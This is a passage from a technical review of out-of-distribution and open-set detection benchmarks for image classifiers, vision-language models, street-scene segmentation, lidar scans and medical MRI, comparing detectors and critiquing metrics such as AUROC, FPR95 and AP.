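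Outlier exposure, which trains the network on examples of unknown images, nearly saturated the small tests. With the softmax score, it raised average AUROC from 93.4% to 98.6% on the external datasets and from 88.9% to 93.2% on the open-set tests. AUROC fell only on TinyImageNet, from 79.8% to 78.7%.

Wang and colleagues then moved to larger images and more classes, using a ResNet-50 and the maximum logit. Ordinary training gave an overall AUROC of 82.7% across the Semantic Shift Benchmark, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Outlier exposure lowered it to 78.9% with images from Places as the outliers, and to 71.5% with YFCC-15M, a very large set of web photographs. The Places outliers slightly improved results on new ImageNet classes, raising AUROC from 80.3% to 82.4% on the easy ones, but worsened them for birds, cars and aircraft.

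The reason appears to be how closely the training outliers resembled the test outliers. On the small tests, the training outliers were 300,000 random images. Wang and colleagues searched these and the known images for the nearest neighbours of test textures and scenes, and found the neighbours among the training outliers. This happened less consistently on the large tests. Across several combinations of data, AUROC also fell as the distance between training outliers and test outliers increased. That is only a correlation, but when they replaced the 300,000 images with the far larger YFCC-15M on the small tests, the results did not match those from the original outliers. A near-perfect score for outlier exposure may therefore reflect a choice of training outliers that happened to resemble the test outliers.

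In 2022, Vaze and colleagues reported a strong positive correlation between classifiers' ordinary accuracy and their open-set scores, and argued that improving the classifier might be enough for good open-set recognition. Later results are mixed. Wang and colleagues found the same relation on small datasets but the reverse on large ones, although the large-scale trend rests on only four training methods. Li and colleagues' comparison of 54 models, described earlier, supports the original finding. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) found that among six vision-language classifiers, the more accurate ones also tended to have better open-set scores. They found no clear relation among seven object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them, and the detector with the best ordinary performance had the worst open-set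 score.

### Seventeen sets of known classes

Most comparisons keep the known classes fixed, usually at ImageNet, and change the unknown ones. The July 2026 audit by De la Jara and colleagues varied the known classes instead. They ran seven detectors on CLIP with 17 datasets of known classes, including bird species, satellite images (EuroSAT) and quick line drawings (Quickdraw). For most of these datasets, the unknown images came from a shared pool based on the ImageNet part of OpenOOD v1.5. No detector was trained on unknown images.

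The table gives FPR95, here the percentage of unknown images missed, with the detectors ordered from the lowest average to the highest. (The softmax and MCM columns use the same formula at different temperatures.)

| Known dataset | Mahalanobis | NegLabel | Max logit | GL-MCM | MCM | Softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 96 | 47 | 75 | 51 | 61 | 68 | 97 |
| ImageNet-200 | 84 | 32 | 47 | 27 | 34 | 36 | 95 |
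| CUB-200 (birds) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 47 | 23 | 77 | 21 |
| Food-101 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 23 | 50 |
| Oxford Pets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 34 | 22 |
| Caltech-101 | 27 | 24 | 34 | 22 | 27 | 34 | 95 |
| EuroSAT | 0 | 38 | 61 | 88 | 98 | 98 | 22 |
| DTD (textures) | 38 | 51 | 76 | 73 | 87 | 86 | 83 |
| Pascal VOC | 27 | 20 | 58 | 38 | 52 | 57 | 93 |
| Quickdraw | 0 | 45 | 40 | 96 | 97 | 97 | 16 |
| Clipart | 37 | 37 | 97 | 82 | 85 | 82 | 100 |
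| Painting | 90 | 50 | 99 | 83 | 90 | 89 | 99 |
| Sketch | 56 | 42 | 97 | 83 | 88 | 88 | 99 |
| Infograph | 81 | 49 | 100 | 86 | 87 | 90 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17 | 36 | 15 | 18 | 18 | 24 | 70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 39 | 89 | 65 | 68 | 83 | 87 | 78 |
| MNIST | 0 | 70 | 24 | 32 | 32 | 35 | 33 |
| Mean without DTD | 35 | 37 | 51 | 52 | 56 | 64 | 68 |
| Worst without DTD | 96 | 89 | 100 | 96 | 98 | 98 | 100 |

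Every detector missed more than 80% of unknown images for at least one known dataset. Mahalanobis distance had the best average but missed 96% on ImageNet-1K. NegLabel had the lowest worst-case miss rate, at 89%. Rankings also reversed between datasets. Energy missed the most unknown images of all seven detectors on ImageNet-1K but was second best on Quickdraw, and the maximum logit was worse than MCM on ImageNet-1K but far better on birds. De la Jara and colleagues attribute such reversals mainly to level and sharpness, because each score discards one kind of evidence and the known classes determine which kind matters.

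The order of the scores also depended on the vision-language model and the number of known classes. In a separate comparison, De la Jara and colleagues replaced CLIP with two newer models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, and tested the five scores that need only class names. The best score depended on the model in 7 of 13 groups of known data. In 33 of the 39 combinations of model and data, the best score stayed best in over 95% of resamples, so near-ties were rare. Adding more ImageNet classes to the known list worsened the maximum logit relative to MCM, so a company that expands a product's list of classes could need a different detector.

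The audit is partly a stress test, and its worst figures need careful interpretation because De la Jara and colleagues did not remove categories from the shared pool that also appear in the known dataset. When the known images are paintings, a photograph of the same kind of object may count as unknown, and a detector that relies on class names will accept it. They excluded the DTD textures from the averages because the pool contains images from that collection. At the other extreme, a Mahalanobis detector separates satellite images from ordinary photographs without error, but this is a fairly easy task.

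A fairer check uses only the five known datasets with their own OpenOOD tests: the two ImageNet sets, the two CIFAR sets and MNIST. The maximum logit and GL-MCM never miss more than 80% on these, so the finding that every detector fails this badly somewhere depends on the looser tests. The detectors' rankings still reverse between datasets. Mahalanobis distance is the best of the seven on CIFAR-100 and nearly the worst on ImageNet-1K, while NegLabel is the best on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-100.

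NegLabel's extra words explain part of its failure. The method is supposed to choose words suited to the known classes, but each time its list overlapped by about 90% with the one it chose for ImageNet. Compared with MCM, those words cut the share of missed images by 13 percentage points on ImageNet but raised it by 7 points on CIFAR-100 and 38 on MNIST.

De la Jara and colleagues reduced these differences with a combined score that rejects an image if any of three scores is unusually low. Over the five stricter tests, it lowered MCM's average miss rate from 43% to 31%. The gap between the best and worst of the five scores based on class names shrank from 30 points to 3. However, they developed the score on smaller versions of the same tests. When they applied the MCM version unchanged to the two newer models, the averages improved but results on five of the ten individual tests got worse.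 CLIP labelled only 38% of the MNIST digits correctly, so it would not have been a usable digit reader even with perfect rejection.

### Unknown objects on a sorting machine

To get clean data, Krumpl and colleagues photographed the objects themselves. Their dataset has over 3.1 million images in 444 classes, mostly foods such as nuts, grains and beans. Each object fell once past the camera of a prototype industrial sorting machine, against a constant blue background. Known and unknown objects from the machine therefore share a camera and lighting, so the dataset isolates semantic shift better than most photograph collections do.

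The four known sets cover 7 almond products, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 seeds and kernels, and 324 undamaged foods. Near unknowns are other foods, and far unknowns are things like glass and stones. Extreme unknowns come from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places and Textures, and synthetic unknowns imitate faults such as camera failures and corrupted data. Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 post-hoc detectors on two kinds of network, both of which classified 93% to 96% of the known test images correctly.

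They argue that a food company would not accept losing 5% of its good product, so they also set the threshold to accept 99% of known objects. The table gives the percentage of unknown objects missed at each setting:

| Detector | Near: 95% / 99% | Far: 95% / 99% | Extreme: 95% / 99% | Synthetic: 95% / 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 36 / 55 | 20 / 37 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 44 / 66 | 34 / 58 | 19 / 39 | 20 / 35 |
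| OpenMax | 44 / 80 | 36 / 80 | 20 / 61 | 27 / 64 |
| Energy | 60 / 79 | 49 / 70 | 56 / 67 | 54 / 69 |
| Softmax | 69 / 88 | 61 / 83 | 57 / 76 | 62 / 80 |

GRAM, the best detector, uses a Gram matrix, which records how strongly pairs of features respond together at several layers of the network. It rejected every extreme unknown, whereas the softmax score accepted more than half of them as food. OpenMax did about as well as nearest neighbours on near and far unknowns at the 95% setting but much worse at 99%, a difference that benchmarks stopping at 95% would not show.

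Even GRAM, with almond products as the known classes, accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts at the 95% setting. These mistakes are harder to excuse than its confusion of glass shards with almond shells of a similar outline. Larger networks, including CLIP, had no clear advantage.

The ranking also differs from that on ImageNet. Detectors that use features did best here, while methods that alter the network's internal values, such as ReAct and ASH, did poorly, although they do well on ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the machine's uniform images give each class a more regular cluster of features. Their results may overstate how well some detectors handle the far unknowns, because they tuned settings on images of six other non-food classes from the same machine. A plant facing an unforeseen contaminant would have no such images to tune on.

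### Classes that lose out

A single score also hides differences between known classes. A system that accepts and correctly labels 90% of the images in half its classes and 50% in the other half has an average of 70%, the same as a system that does so for 70% of the images in every class. Their coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) differ, at about 0.29 for the first system and 0 for the second.

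In *GHOST* (2025), Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues calculated this coefficient for detectors on ImageNet. They set one threshold for all classes so that the detector wrongly accepted 10% of unknown images, then measured the share of each known class that the system both accepted and labelled correctly. With NINCO as the unknown images and a large transformer network called MAE-H, the coefficient was 0.45 for the softmax score, 0.50 for the maximum logit and 0.68 for energy. As they made the threshold stricter, the softmax detector rejected images from the classes that were already hardest to recognise much faster than images from the easy ones.

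Their own detector, GHOST, corrects for differences between classes. For the predicted class $k$, it uses the mean $\mu_{k,d}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{k,d}$ of each feature $d$ among training images, and divides the class's logit by the image's total deviation:

$$S_{\text{GHOST}} = \frac{z_k}{\sum_d |f_d(x) - \mu_{k,d}| / \sigma_{k,d}}$$

A class whose images vary widely has large standard deviations, so an unusual member of that class loses less of its score. GHOST's coefficient in the same test was 0.21. GHOST also had the best overall AUROC on NINCO, 91% compared with 83% for softmax. Rabinowitz and colleagues evaluated their own method, but their per-class measurements of other detectors reveal uneven performance that AUROC cannot show. A detector in a vehicle could have a good average and still reject most images of one rare but important class.

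Their results include another top-ranked method that did poorly on a different benchmark. NNGuide, which multiplies the classifier's confidence by the image's similarity to training images, led the OpenOOD ranking for ImageNet at the time. On NINCO, its AUROC was 55% with the MAE-H network, not far above chance. With another modern network it was 74%, below the softmax baseline's 83%.

### Whether vision-language models remove the problem

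Vision-language models are trained on many kinds of objects, but Miller and colleagues point out that they still classify by choosing from a finite list of class names, the query set. If the correct name is missing, the model will assign another. The closed-set assumption therefore applies to the query set, even if the object appeared in the training data.

They tested this by showing each image twice. The first time, the query set contained all the dataset's class names, and they recorded which answers were correct. The second time, they removed the image's own class name, so every answer was wrong. A good confidence score should be high for the correct answers from the first round and low for every answer from the second.

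When six classifiers were tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with a threshold that kept 95% of their correct answers, only 46% to 58% of the accepted answers were correct, even with the best confidence score for each model. For CLIP, this works out to accepting about 69% of the images whose class was missing from the class list. With a threshold strict enough to make 95% of accepted answers correct, every classifier lost more than 88% of its correct answers.

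The test is severe because ImageNet has many similar classes. If an image shows one breed of dog, removing that breed from the list leaves over a hundred others. Most of the unknowns are therefore near-OOD, so these figures cannot be used to predict how often a model would mistake a ladder for a car. They do show that a model may fail to reject an object it saw in training when the object's name is missing from the list.

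Miller and colleagues added related words from WordNet to the list to cover more nouns, but both ordinary accuracy and open-set performance declined as the list grew. They also tried adding meaningless words such as "braxl" and rejecting any image whose best match was one of them. With 2,500 of these words, a model called ImageBind made fewer than half as many open-set errors, but its accuracy fell from 77% to 68%. CLIP made 30% fewer errors, and its accuracy fell from 62% to 57%.

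Object detectors had more trouble. On 4,952 images of everyday scenes, the seven models produced between about 110,000 and 1.5 million wrong detections when the correct names were missing. At a threshold that kept 95% of correct detections, at best about one in five accepted detections was correct. Random negative entries eliminated all open-set errors for one detector, Detic, giving it a perfect open-set score, but its correct detections fell from 14,670 to 371. An open-set score has to appear beside a measure of the ordinary task, because a system that finds almost nothing can still score perfectly.

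Later results have improved but have not solved the problem. In *Open Horizons*, Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on six CIFAR-10 classes, using features from three frozen networks, and treated the other four classes as unknowns. CLIP's features gave AUROCs of 84% to 88%, far better than the 48% to 71% from two networks without language training. That comparison overstates CLIP's performance, because Wang and colleagues reached about 92% on this kind of split with a small network trained from scratch on the known classes. Setting the threshold in *Open Horizons* to reject 95% of unknown images also meant rejecting 38% to 52% of known ones.

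In the 2026 audit, the lowest miss rate for CLIP on the full ImageNet test was 41.5%. It came from CSP, a method related to NegLabel that groups its extra words. On CIFAR-100, CSP's miss rate was 81%, about the same as that of MCM, which uses no extra words.

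## Tests on urban street scenes

Street-scene tests use anomaly segmentation and score every pixel or laser point. Most camera tests build on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs in which annotators assigned pixels to 19 classes such as road, car and person. Developers train a segmentation network on its 2,975 training images, and objects outside the 19 classes count as unknown.

Some objects are hard to classify as known or unknown. A rickshaw, for example, may or may not count as known to a network trained to recognize cars. Cityscapes photographs also show things that have no class of their own, such as bridges, advertisement posts and the backs of street signs. These appeared in the training images, but the network learned no label for them, so the main tests exclude their pixels from the score.

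### Staged, pasted and downloaded obstacles

Lost and Found, from 2016, was one of the first such tests. Its makers placed objects on German streets and photographed them with a camera setup like that of Cityscapes. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* points out that Lost and Found counts children and bicycles as anomalies, although both appear in the Cityscapes training images, and that its 1,203 test images are video frames from only 13 scenes with nine types of object.

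Fishyscapes followed in 2019 with two sets. One contains 375 Lost and Found images, relabelled so that the score also covers the scene beyond the road. The other, Static, consists of Cityscapes images with objects pasted in from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs (Yan and Elger, 2026, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*). Pasting takes little work, but a detector may respond to the edges or lighting of the pasted patch instead of the object.

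The 2021 benchmark SegmentMeIfYouCan has two tracks with real photographs. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 web images, each of a different scene. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists elephants, cows, boat trailers, a tent and a piano among the dataset's anomalies. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images of objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, which researchers placed on roads in Germany and Switzerland. This track tests whether a model can tell if the road ahead is clear, so any object on the road counts as an obstacle, even if its class is known.

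| Test set | Test images | Unknown objects | Weather and light | Region scored | Unknown share of scored pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 1,203 | Placed on streets | Clear | Road | 0.8% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 275 | Placed on streets | Clear | Most of the scene | 0.3% (validation images) |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | Found in web images | Clear, snow | Most of the scene | 14% |
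| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | Placed on roads | Clear, snow, night | Road | 0.3% |

These sets are small for a safety claim. RoadObstacle21 contains 388 separate obstacle regions. Even if a detector found all of them, its true miss rate could be as high as about 0.8%, the usual 95% upper limit for zero misses in 388 independent trials. The benchmark also has 85 images taken at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but *SegmentMeIfYouCan* leaves them out of its experiments because they differ so much from the training data. The paper warns that the benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment".

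### Scores from 2021 to 2026

The original 2021 baselines included several scores developed for whole images. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) compares a new detector with methods from after 2021, and the table lists its figures beside those baselines. Each cell gives AP and then FPR95, which here is the share of ordinary pixels falsely flagged. The baseline figures for Fishyscapes come from its 100 validation images.

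| Method | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (baseline) | 28.0 / 72.0 | 15.7 / 16.6 | 5.6 / 40.5 |
| Mahalanobis (baseline) | 20.0 / 87.0 | 20.9 / 13.1 | 32.9 / 8.7 |
| Maximised entropy (baseline) | 85.5 / 15.0 | 85.1 / 0.8 | 44.3 / 37.7 |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 | 74.8 / 2.7 |
| MultiShiftSeg (2024) | 91.9 / 4.9 | 95.3 / 0.07 | – |
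| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 | 93.6 / 0.5 |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.07 | 77.8 / 11.6 |

The AP columns can't be compared directly, because random guessing scores about 14% on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3% on RoadObstacle21. The softmax baseline scores 28.0% on RoadAnomaly21, which is twice the chance level, and 15.7% on RoadObstacle21, which is about fifty times chance.

Results on both tracks have improved greatly since 2021, and the best AP now exceeds 95%. But a lead on one dataset does not carry over to the others. PixOOD has the highest AP on Fishyscapes, yet it scores below the best 2021 baseline on RoadAnomaly21. LARAD shows the opposite pattern. Mu and colleagues trained it partly on images in which they had moved familiar background objects, such as roadside ones, onto the road to teach it which positions are abnormal. They suggest that this reliance on layout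 makes LARAD less sensitive to the very small, isolated obstacles common in Fishyscapes. Its AP was 98.0% on the pasted objects of Fishyscapes Static, about 20 points higher than on the real ones.

Maximised entropy, the strongest baseline, is a form of outlier exposure. It pastes objects from COCO, another collection of everyday photographs, into street scenes and trains the network to be uncertain about them. LARAD and several other recent methods also train on pasted COCO objects, which the benchmark allows. COCO's categories include elephants, cows, horses, airplanes and boats, which all appear as anomalies in RoadAnomaly21. The high scores may therefore partly reflect training on outliers that resemble the test outliers, as happened on the small photograph benchmarks. Objects outside COCO's categories, such as a piano or a sleigh, are a better test of whether these detectors recognise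 novelty.

Even at its FPR95 of 2.5% on RoadAnomaly21, LARAD falsely flags about 19,000 pixels in an average image of 1,280 by 720 pixels. A car at 50 km/h travels about one metre in the 0.07 seconds LARAD takes to process an image on a desktop graphics card, and about five metres in the 0.37 seconds the slowest method in the comparison takes on different hardware.

### Why a pixel score can hide a missed object

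If a scene contains one unknown object of 10,000 pixels and another of 100, a detector that finds only the larger one catches 99% of the unknown pixels but half of the objects. FPR95 would not reveal the miss, because its threshold has to catch only 95% of the unknown pixels.

An object that covers few pixels may be just as dangerous as one that covers many. An object's area in the image shrinks with the square of its distance, so a crate that covers 10,000 pixels at 10 metres covers about 100 at 100 metres. A per-pixel score therefore gives the crate about a hundredth of the weight at 100 metres, where the car still has room to stop.

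*SegmentMeIfYouCan* therefore adds component-wise metrics, which count connected regions and give each the same weight. The usual measure of a match is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area that either of them covers. The benchmark uses an adjusted version. For a true unknown region $k$, let $\hat K(k)$ be all predicted regions that touch it, and $A(k)$ the pixels that belong to other true regions:

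$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat K(k)|}{|(k \cup \hat K(k)) \setminus A(k)|}$$

If a single prediction of 210 pixels covers two neighbouring boxes of 100 pixels each, ordinary IoU gives each box 100/210, or 0.48. The adjusted version leaves the other box's pixels out of the denominator and gives 100/110, or 0.91. The reasoning is that a car needs to know the area is blocked but does not need a separate outline for each box.

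A true region counts as found (TP) if its sIoU exceeds a chosen level, and as missed (FN) otherwise. A predicted region is a false positive (FP) if too small a share of its pixels is really unknown. The counts combine into one score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FN + FP}$$

On RoadObstacle21, maximised entropy had a pixel AP of 85.1% and an FPR95 of only 0.8%. But with the required level at 0.5, it missed 177 of the 388 obstacle regions and reported 158 false ones, for an $F_1$ of 56%. With the level lowered to 0.25, it still missed 136. Another baseline, which measures how common a pixel's features were in training, missed 145 regions at the lower level and reported 10,972 false ones, about 34 per image.

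Even these figures depend on a favourable threshold. The benchmark's default procedure picks the threshold that gives the best pixel-level $F_1$ on the labelled test images, which is impossible for a car on an unfamiliar road because it has no labels for what it sees. The procedure also discards predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels on the obstacle track and 500 on the anomaly track, limits chosen to suit the smallest true regions in the test.

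### Counting each sheep

A connected region can contain several objects. Sheep standing close together may form one region, and a detector that marks the whole flock gets full credit. Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *OoDIS*, argue that a vehicle needs to tell such animals apart to track them and anticipate how the scene will change. They relabelled RoadAnomaly21, RoadObstacle21 and the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found with a separate outline for every object. The 262 regions in RoadAnomaly21 became 739 objects.

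Their main metric is also called average precision, but it ranks predicted objects instead of pixels. Each prediction consists of an outline and a confidence score. AP50 is the area under the precision-recall curve when predictions count as correct if their IoU with a true object is at least 50%. A stricter version averages this area over IoU thresholds from 50% to 95%.

One method, Mask2Anomaly, illustrates how far the two kinds of AP can diverge. On RoadAnomaly21 its pixel AP is 88.7%, according to the comparison by Mu and colleagues, while its AP50 for separate objects is 9.0%. UGainS, the best of the three methods in *OoDIS*, averaged an AP50 of 42.8% over the three sets. The results also depend strongly on size:

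| Object size in pixels | UGainS AP50 | Mask2Anomaly AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 19.9 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 55.3 | 53.2 |
| Over 10,000 | 31.7 | 48.3 |

UGainS leads Mask2Anomaly overall because it does better on small objects. The two methods are about equal on medium-sized objects, and Mask2Anomaly is ahead on large ones. UGainS uses Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation network, to outline whatever is at suspicious points.

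Object metrics can be too strict for judging safety. A detector that marks 40% of a ladder fails the IoU test, although the warning might be enough to make a car brake. Merging two sheep into one also lowers the score but may not change what the car should do. A low AP50 therefore does not mean that a vehicle would overlook the same share of hazards. But pixel AP cannot rule that out, and Mu and colleagues report only pixel metrics for LARAD.

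### Unknown objects in laser scans

Self-driving cars often carry a lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) presents a public test for this sensor, recorded with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras on one vehicle. The team chose objects that do not occur in the training data, such as a computer monitor and a surfboard. Two spotters watched a quiet road while a third person put the objects down, and a driver then passed at up to 50 km/h.

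*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) says STU balances coverage and realism better because it includes both staged and naturally occurring anomalies. However, the STU researchers staged 68 of the 70 sequences with anomalies and came across objects by chance in only two. They made all the recordings on clear days.

The imbalance is much worse than in most photographs. A scan has around 100,000 points, and a few dozen of them belong to an unknown object. The table shows results on the 51 hidden test sequences. The first three detectors are baselines from the dataset's paper. RbA, short for "rejected by all", gives a high score to points that fit none of the known classes, and the ensemble uses three separately trained networks. The fourth detector, NDP, comes from *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

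| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 | AP | Objects found | Recognition quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 84.5 | 81.5 | 1.0 | 26.1 | 2.1 |
| RbA | 66.4 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 24.0 | 3.2 |
| Ensemble | 86.7 | 58.1 | 5.2 | 16.8 | 10.4 |
| NDP | 99.3 | 3.3 | 61.3 | 25.6 | 31.3 |

RbA had reached an average precision above 90% on both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks, which use photographs, but this success did not transfer to laser scans. Nekrasov and colleagues show one failure in which the network confidently labels a chair on the road as a vehicle.

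NDP creates artificial bumps by raising patches of road surface in ordinary scans, labels them as unknown, and trains the network on them. A second component learns the usual distribution of the network's outputs for each known class and adjusts the anomaly score accordingly. AP rises from 5% to 61%, but NDP finds about a quarter of the objects, no more than the maximum logit does.

The two detectors differ in their false alarms. Recognition quality (RQ) counts a prediction as correct when its IoU with a true object exceeds 50%:

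$$RQ = \frac{TP}{TP + \tfrac{1}{2}FP + \tfrac{1}{2}FN}$$

For every 100 true objects, the maximum logit and NDP each find 26. The maximum logit's RQ of 2.1% implies about 2,300 false objects, while NDP produces only about 38. This is a large practical improvement, even though three quarters of the objects still fail the 50% test. Some of those failures are probably partial detections, since the NDP paper reports that the method's outlines do not always match the labelled boundaries.

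NDP also did much worse on the hidden test than on the 19 public validation sequences, where it found 50.5% of objects. The baselines found about the same share on both sets, so the test objects are not harder for every detector. NDP's developers compared design choices on the validation data, which may explain part of the gap.

A low false-positive rate can still mean many false alarms. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) added camera information to LIDO, a lidar detector that compares each point's features with those of the known classes. This cut FPR95 on the validation scans from 34.9% to 10.6%. Those scans contain 193.9 million scored points, of which 87,499 are anomalous. At 95% recall, the improved detector still flags 20.55 million ordinary points. That is about 10,500 per scan, compared with an average of about 42 anomalous points caught per scan. NDP's validation FPR95 of 1.4%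 would correspond to about 1,400 wrongly flagged points per scan.

### *DriveOSS*: five conditions and a fixed threshold

The driving dataset by Yan and colleagues extends such tests to bad weather. It has 12,661 frames from 52 scenes, and each frame has one lidar scan and six camera images. The unknown objects include ladders, shopping carts, backpacks and wooden boards. The researchers placed some of them on or beside the road and encountered others during normal driving. The 19 known classes come from SemanticKITTI, an older collection of lidar scans, and differ somewhat from those of Cityscapes.

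| Condition | All frames | Test frames | Unknown points in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 6,591 | 1,766 | 885,729 |
| Cloudy | 2,230 | 666 | 71,440 |
| Rain | 1,878 | 618 | 66,509 |
| Snow | 1,055 | 352 | 89,803 |
| Night | 907 | 357 | 42,979 |

The scores combine all conditions, and 77% of the unknown points in the test set are in clear scenes. A detector could miss every unknown object at night and lose less than 4% of its recall. Each condition other than clear weather has only two test sequences, so separate scores for snow or night would come from very few places.

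Annotators labelled the known classes in the same frames as the unknown objects, unlike in STU's anomaly sequences, so Yan and colleagues can measure how rejecting points as unknown affects recognition of the known classes. They set each detector's threshold to catch 95% of the unknown points in 17 validation sequences, then kept it fixed for 16 test sequences recorded elsewhere. In the table, "unknown IoU" is the overlap between the points flagged at this threshold and the points that are actually unknown. M4F3D, P3Former and LCPS are segmentation networks, and all the detectors listed use lidar alone.

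| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 | AP | Unknown IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | 91.70 | 32.66 | 4.44 | 1.07 |
| P3Former with RbA | 89.80 | 45.94 | 3.53 | 0.51 |
| LCPS with softmax | 78.76 | 47.32 | 1.11 | 0.61 |
| M4F3D with softmax | 79.43 | 98.74 | 10.27 | 0.30 |
| M4F3D with RbA | 67.91 | 100.00 | 12.57 | 0.32 |
| P3Former with softmax | 26.35 | 99.50 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

LIDO has the best AUROC, 91.70%, which would look respectable on a photograph benchmark, but its unknown IoU at the fixed threshold is 1.07%. The number of false points per correct one is the reciprocal of this IoU, about 93, minus the reciprocal of the recall. For any reasonable recall, LIDO therefore flags roughly 92 ordinary points for each unknown point it catches. If it caught 95% of the unknown points, as it did in validation, that would be about 27,000 false points per frame. LIDO does better than detectors that flag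 almost everything, which have an unknown IoU of around 0.3%, but it is far from usable at this setting.

The detector with the highest AP, 12.57%, has an FPR95 of 100%. Suppose 100 of 10,000 points are unknown, and a detector gives its highest scores to 12 of them and the same low score to every other point. It reaches 12% recall with perfect precision and the remaining recall at 1% precision, so its AP is about 13%. To catch 95 of the 100 unknown points, it has to flag every point, so its FPR95 is 100%. Detecting a few easy unknown points is enough to raise AP, while FPR95 depends on the hardest ones a detector must find to reach 95% recall.

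In the last row of the table, P3Former's AUROC of 26% is below chance, meaning the network usually assigns higher confidence to unknown objects than to known ones. Applying RbA to P3Former raises AUROC to 90%, but applying it to LCPS lowers AUROC from 79% to 51%. As with vision-language models, the best scoring method depends on the network.

Rejection also damages the recognition of known classes. LIDO's average IoU over the 19 known classes on the test scenes falls from 41.0% without a detector to 23.0% with the threshold applied. For cars it drops from 68% to 39%, and for traffic signs from 70% to 0.2%, so the system discards nearly all the signs it had recognised. A less demanding threshold would preserve more of them but miss more unknown objects.

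Adding a camera gave mixed results. Camera input raised M4F3D's average IoU for known classes on ordinary scenes from 35% to 48%, but its AUROC for unknown objects fell with all five scores that Yan and colleagues tried. Zhang and colleagues found a related conflict in *ReinSeg*. When they let training change LIDO's lidar features and scoring, recognition of known classes rose from 53% to 79%, but FPR95 also rose, from 11% to 52%. The cameras helped at high recall only when they froze LIDO and limited how far the images could alter each point's features.

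None of the detectors tested on *DriveOSS* was trained with artificial outliers, and NDP, the strongest method on STU, was not tested on it. The poor results therefore apply only to the detectors tested, and a method trained with outliers might do considerably better. Yan and colleagues state that benchmark performance does not establish readiness for deployment, citing the limited range of places, sensors and objects.

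### Time, distance and the car's response

The scores above treat each image or scan separately, although a car's sensors record an obstacle many times as the car approaches. Suppose one detector marks an entire ladder in five of ten frames and another marks half of it in all ten. Both catch half of the unknown points, but software that tracks objects over time would handle the two outputs differently. STU and *DriveOSS* contain sequences that could be used to test for this difference, but their published results use single scans. In *OoDIS*, Nekrasov and colleagues list three video datasets for tracking unknown objects, with staged or simulated scenes. Yan and Elger describe a simulated video dataset with measures of delay and of consistency over time. The leaderboards used in most papers do not include these measures.

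The headline scores take little account of distance. Nekrasov and colleagues labelled objects up to 150 metres away in STU but score only those within 50 metres, because their main training data have no labels beyond that. With a one-second delay and firm braking at 7 m/s², a car stops in about 28 metres from 50 km/h and about 83 metres from 100 km/h. The test therefore covers the stopping distance at town speeds but leaves out much of the range that matters on a motorway. *ReinSeg* reports AP by distance, but only within the same 50 metres.

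These tests also leave out the car's response. FPR95 counts false points equally wherever they fall, although a thousand in the lane ahead could stop the car and a thousand on a hedge might have no effect on the drive. In *ReinSeg*, 19.84 million of the 20.55 million false points at 95% recall lie on the road surface. How often a car would brake for them depends on how its software groups points into obstacles and how long an obstacle must persist before the car reacts.

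## Tests on medical MRI

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produces a three-dimensional grid of small volumes called voxels. The machine's settings determine how bright each tissue looks. Fluid in the brain is dark in a T1-weighted scan and bright in a T2-weighted one, so two scans of the same healthy brain can look very different. Brightness values also have no fixed scale and vary between scanners.

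A scan can be unfamiliar because it shows a disease absent from training, because it comes from a new scanner or protocol, or because it is corrupted or shows the wrong thing. The design document of the *Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge 2024* gives a separate use for detecting each. Flagging an unseen disease can move the patient up the queue for a radiologist. Flagging a new protocol can show developers that the model needs updating, and flagging a corrupted scan keeps bad data out of later analysis. A clinic might also repeat a blurred scan before the patient goes home.

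The right response is least clear for a new scanner. If the network still works on the scanner's images, a detector that rejects them all makes the network useless to that hospital. Zhang and colleagues would count those rejections as false alarms. But Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue in *OpenMIBOOD* that detecting such scans can matter more than tolerating them, because medical training sets are often small and a network trained on them may never generalise well. Either way, staff have to work out whether an alarm was caused by a stroke, a new scanner or a patient who moved.

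### An easy test and a harder one

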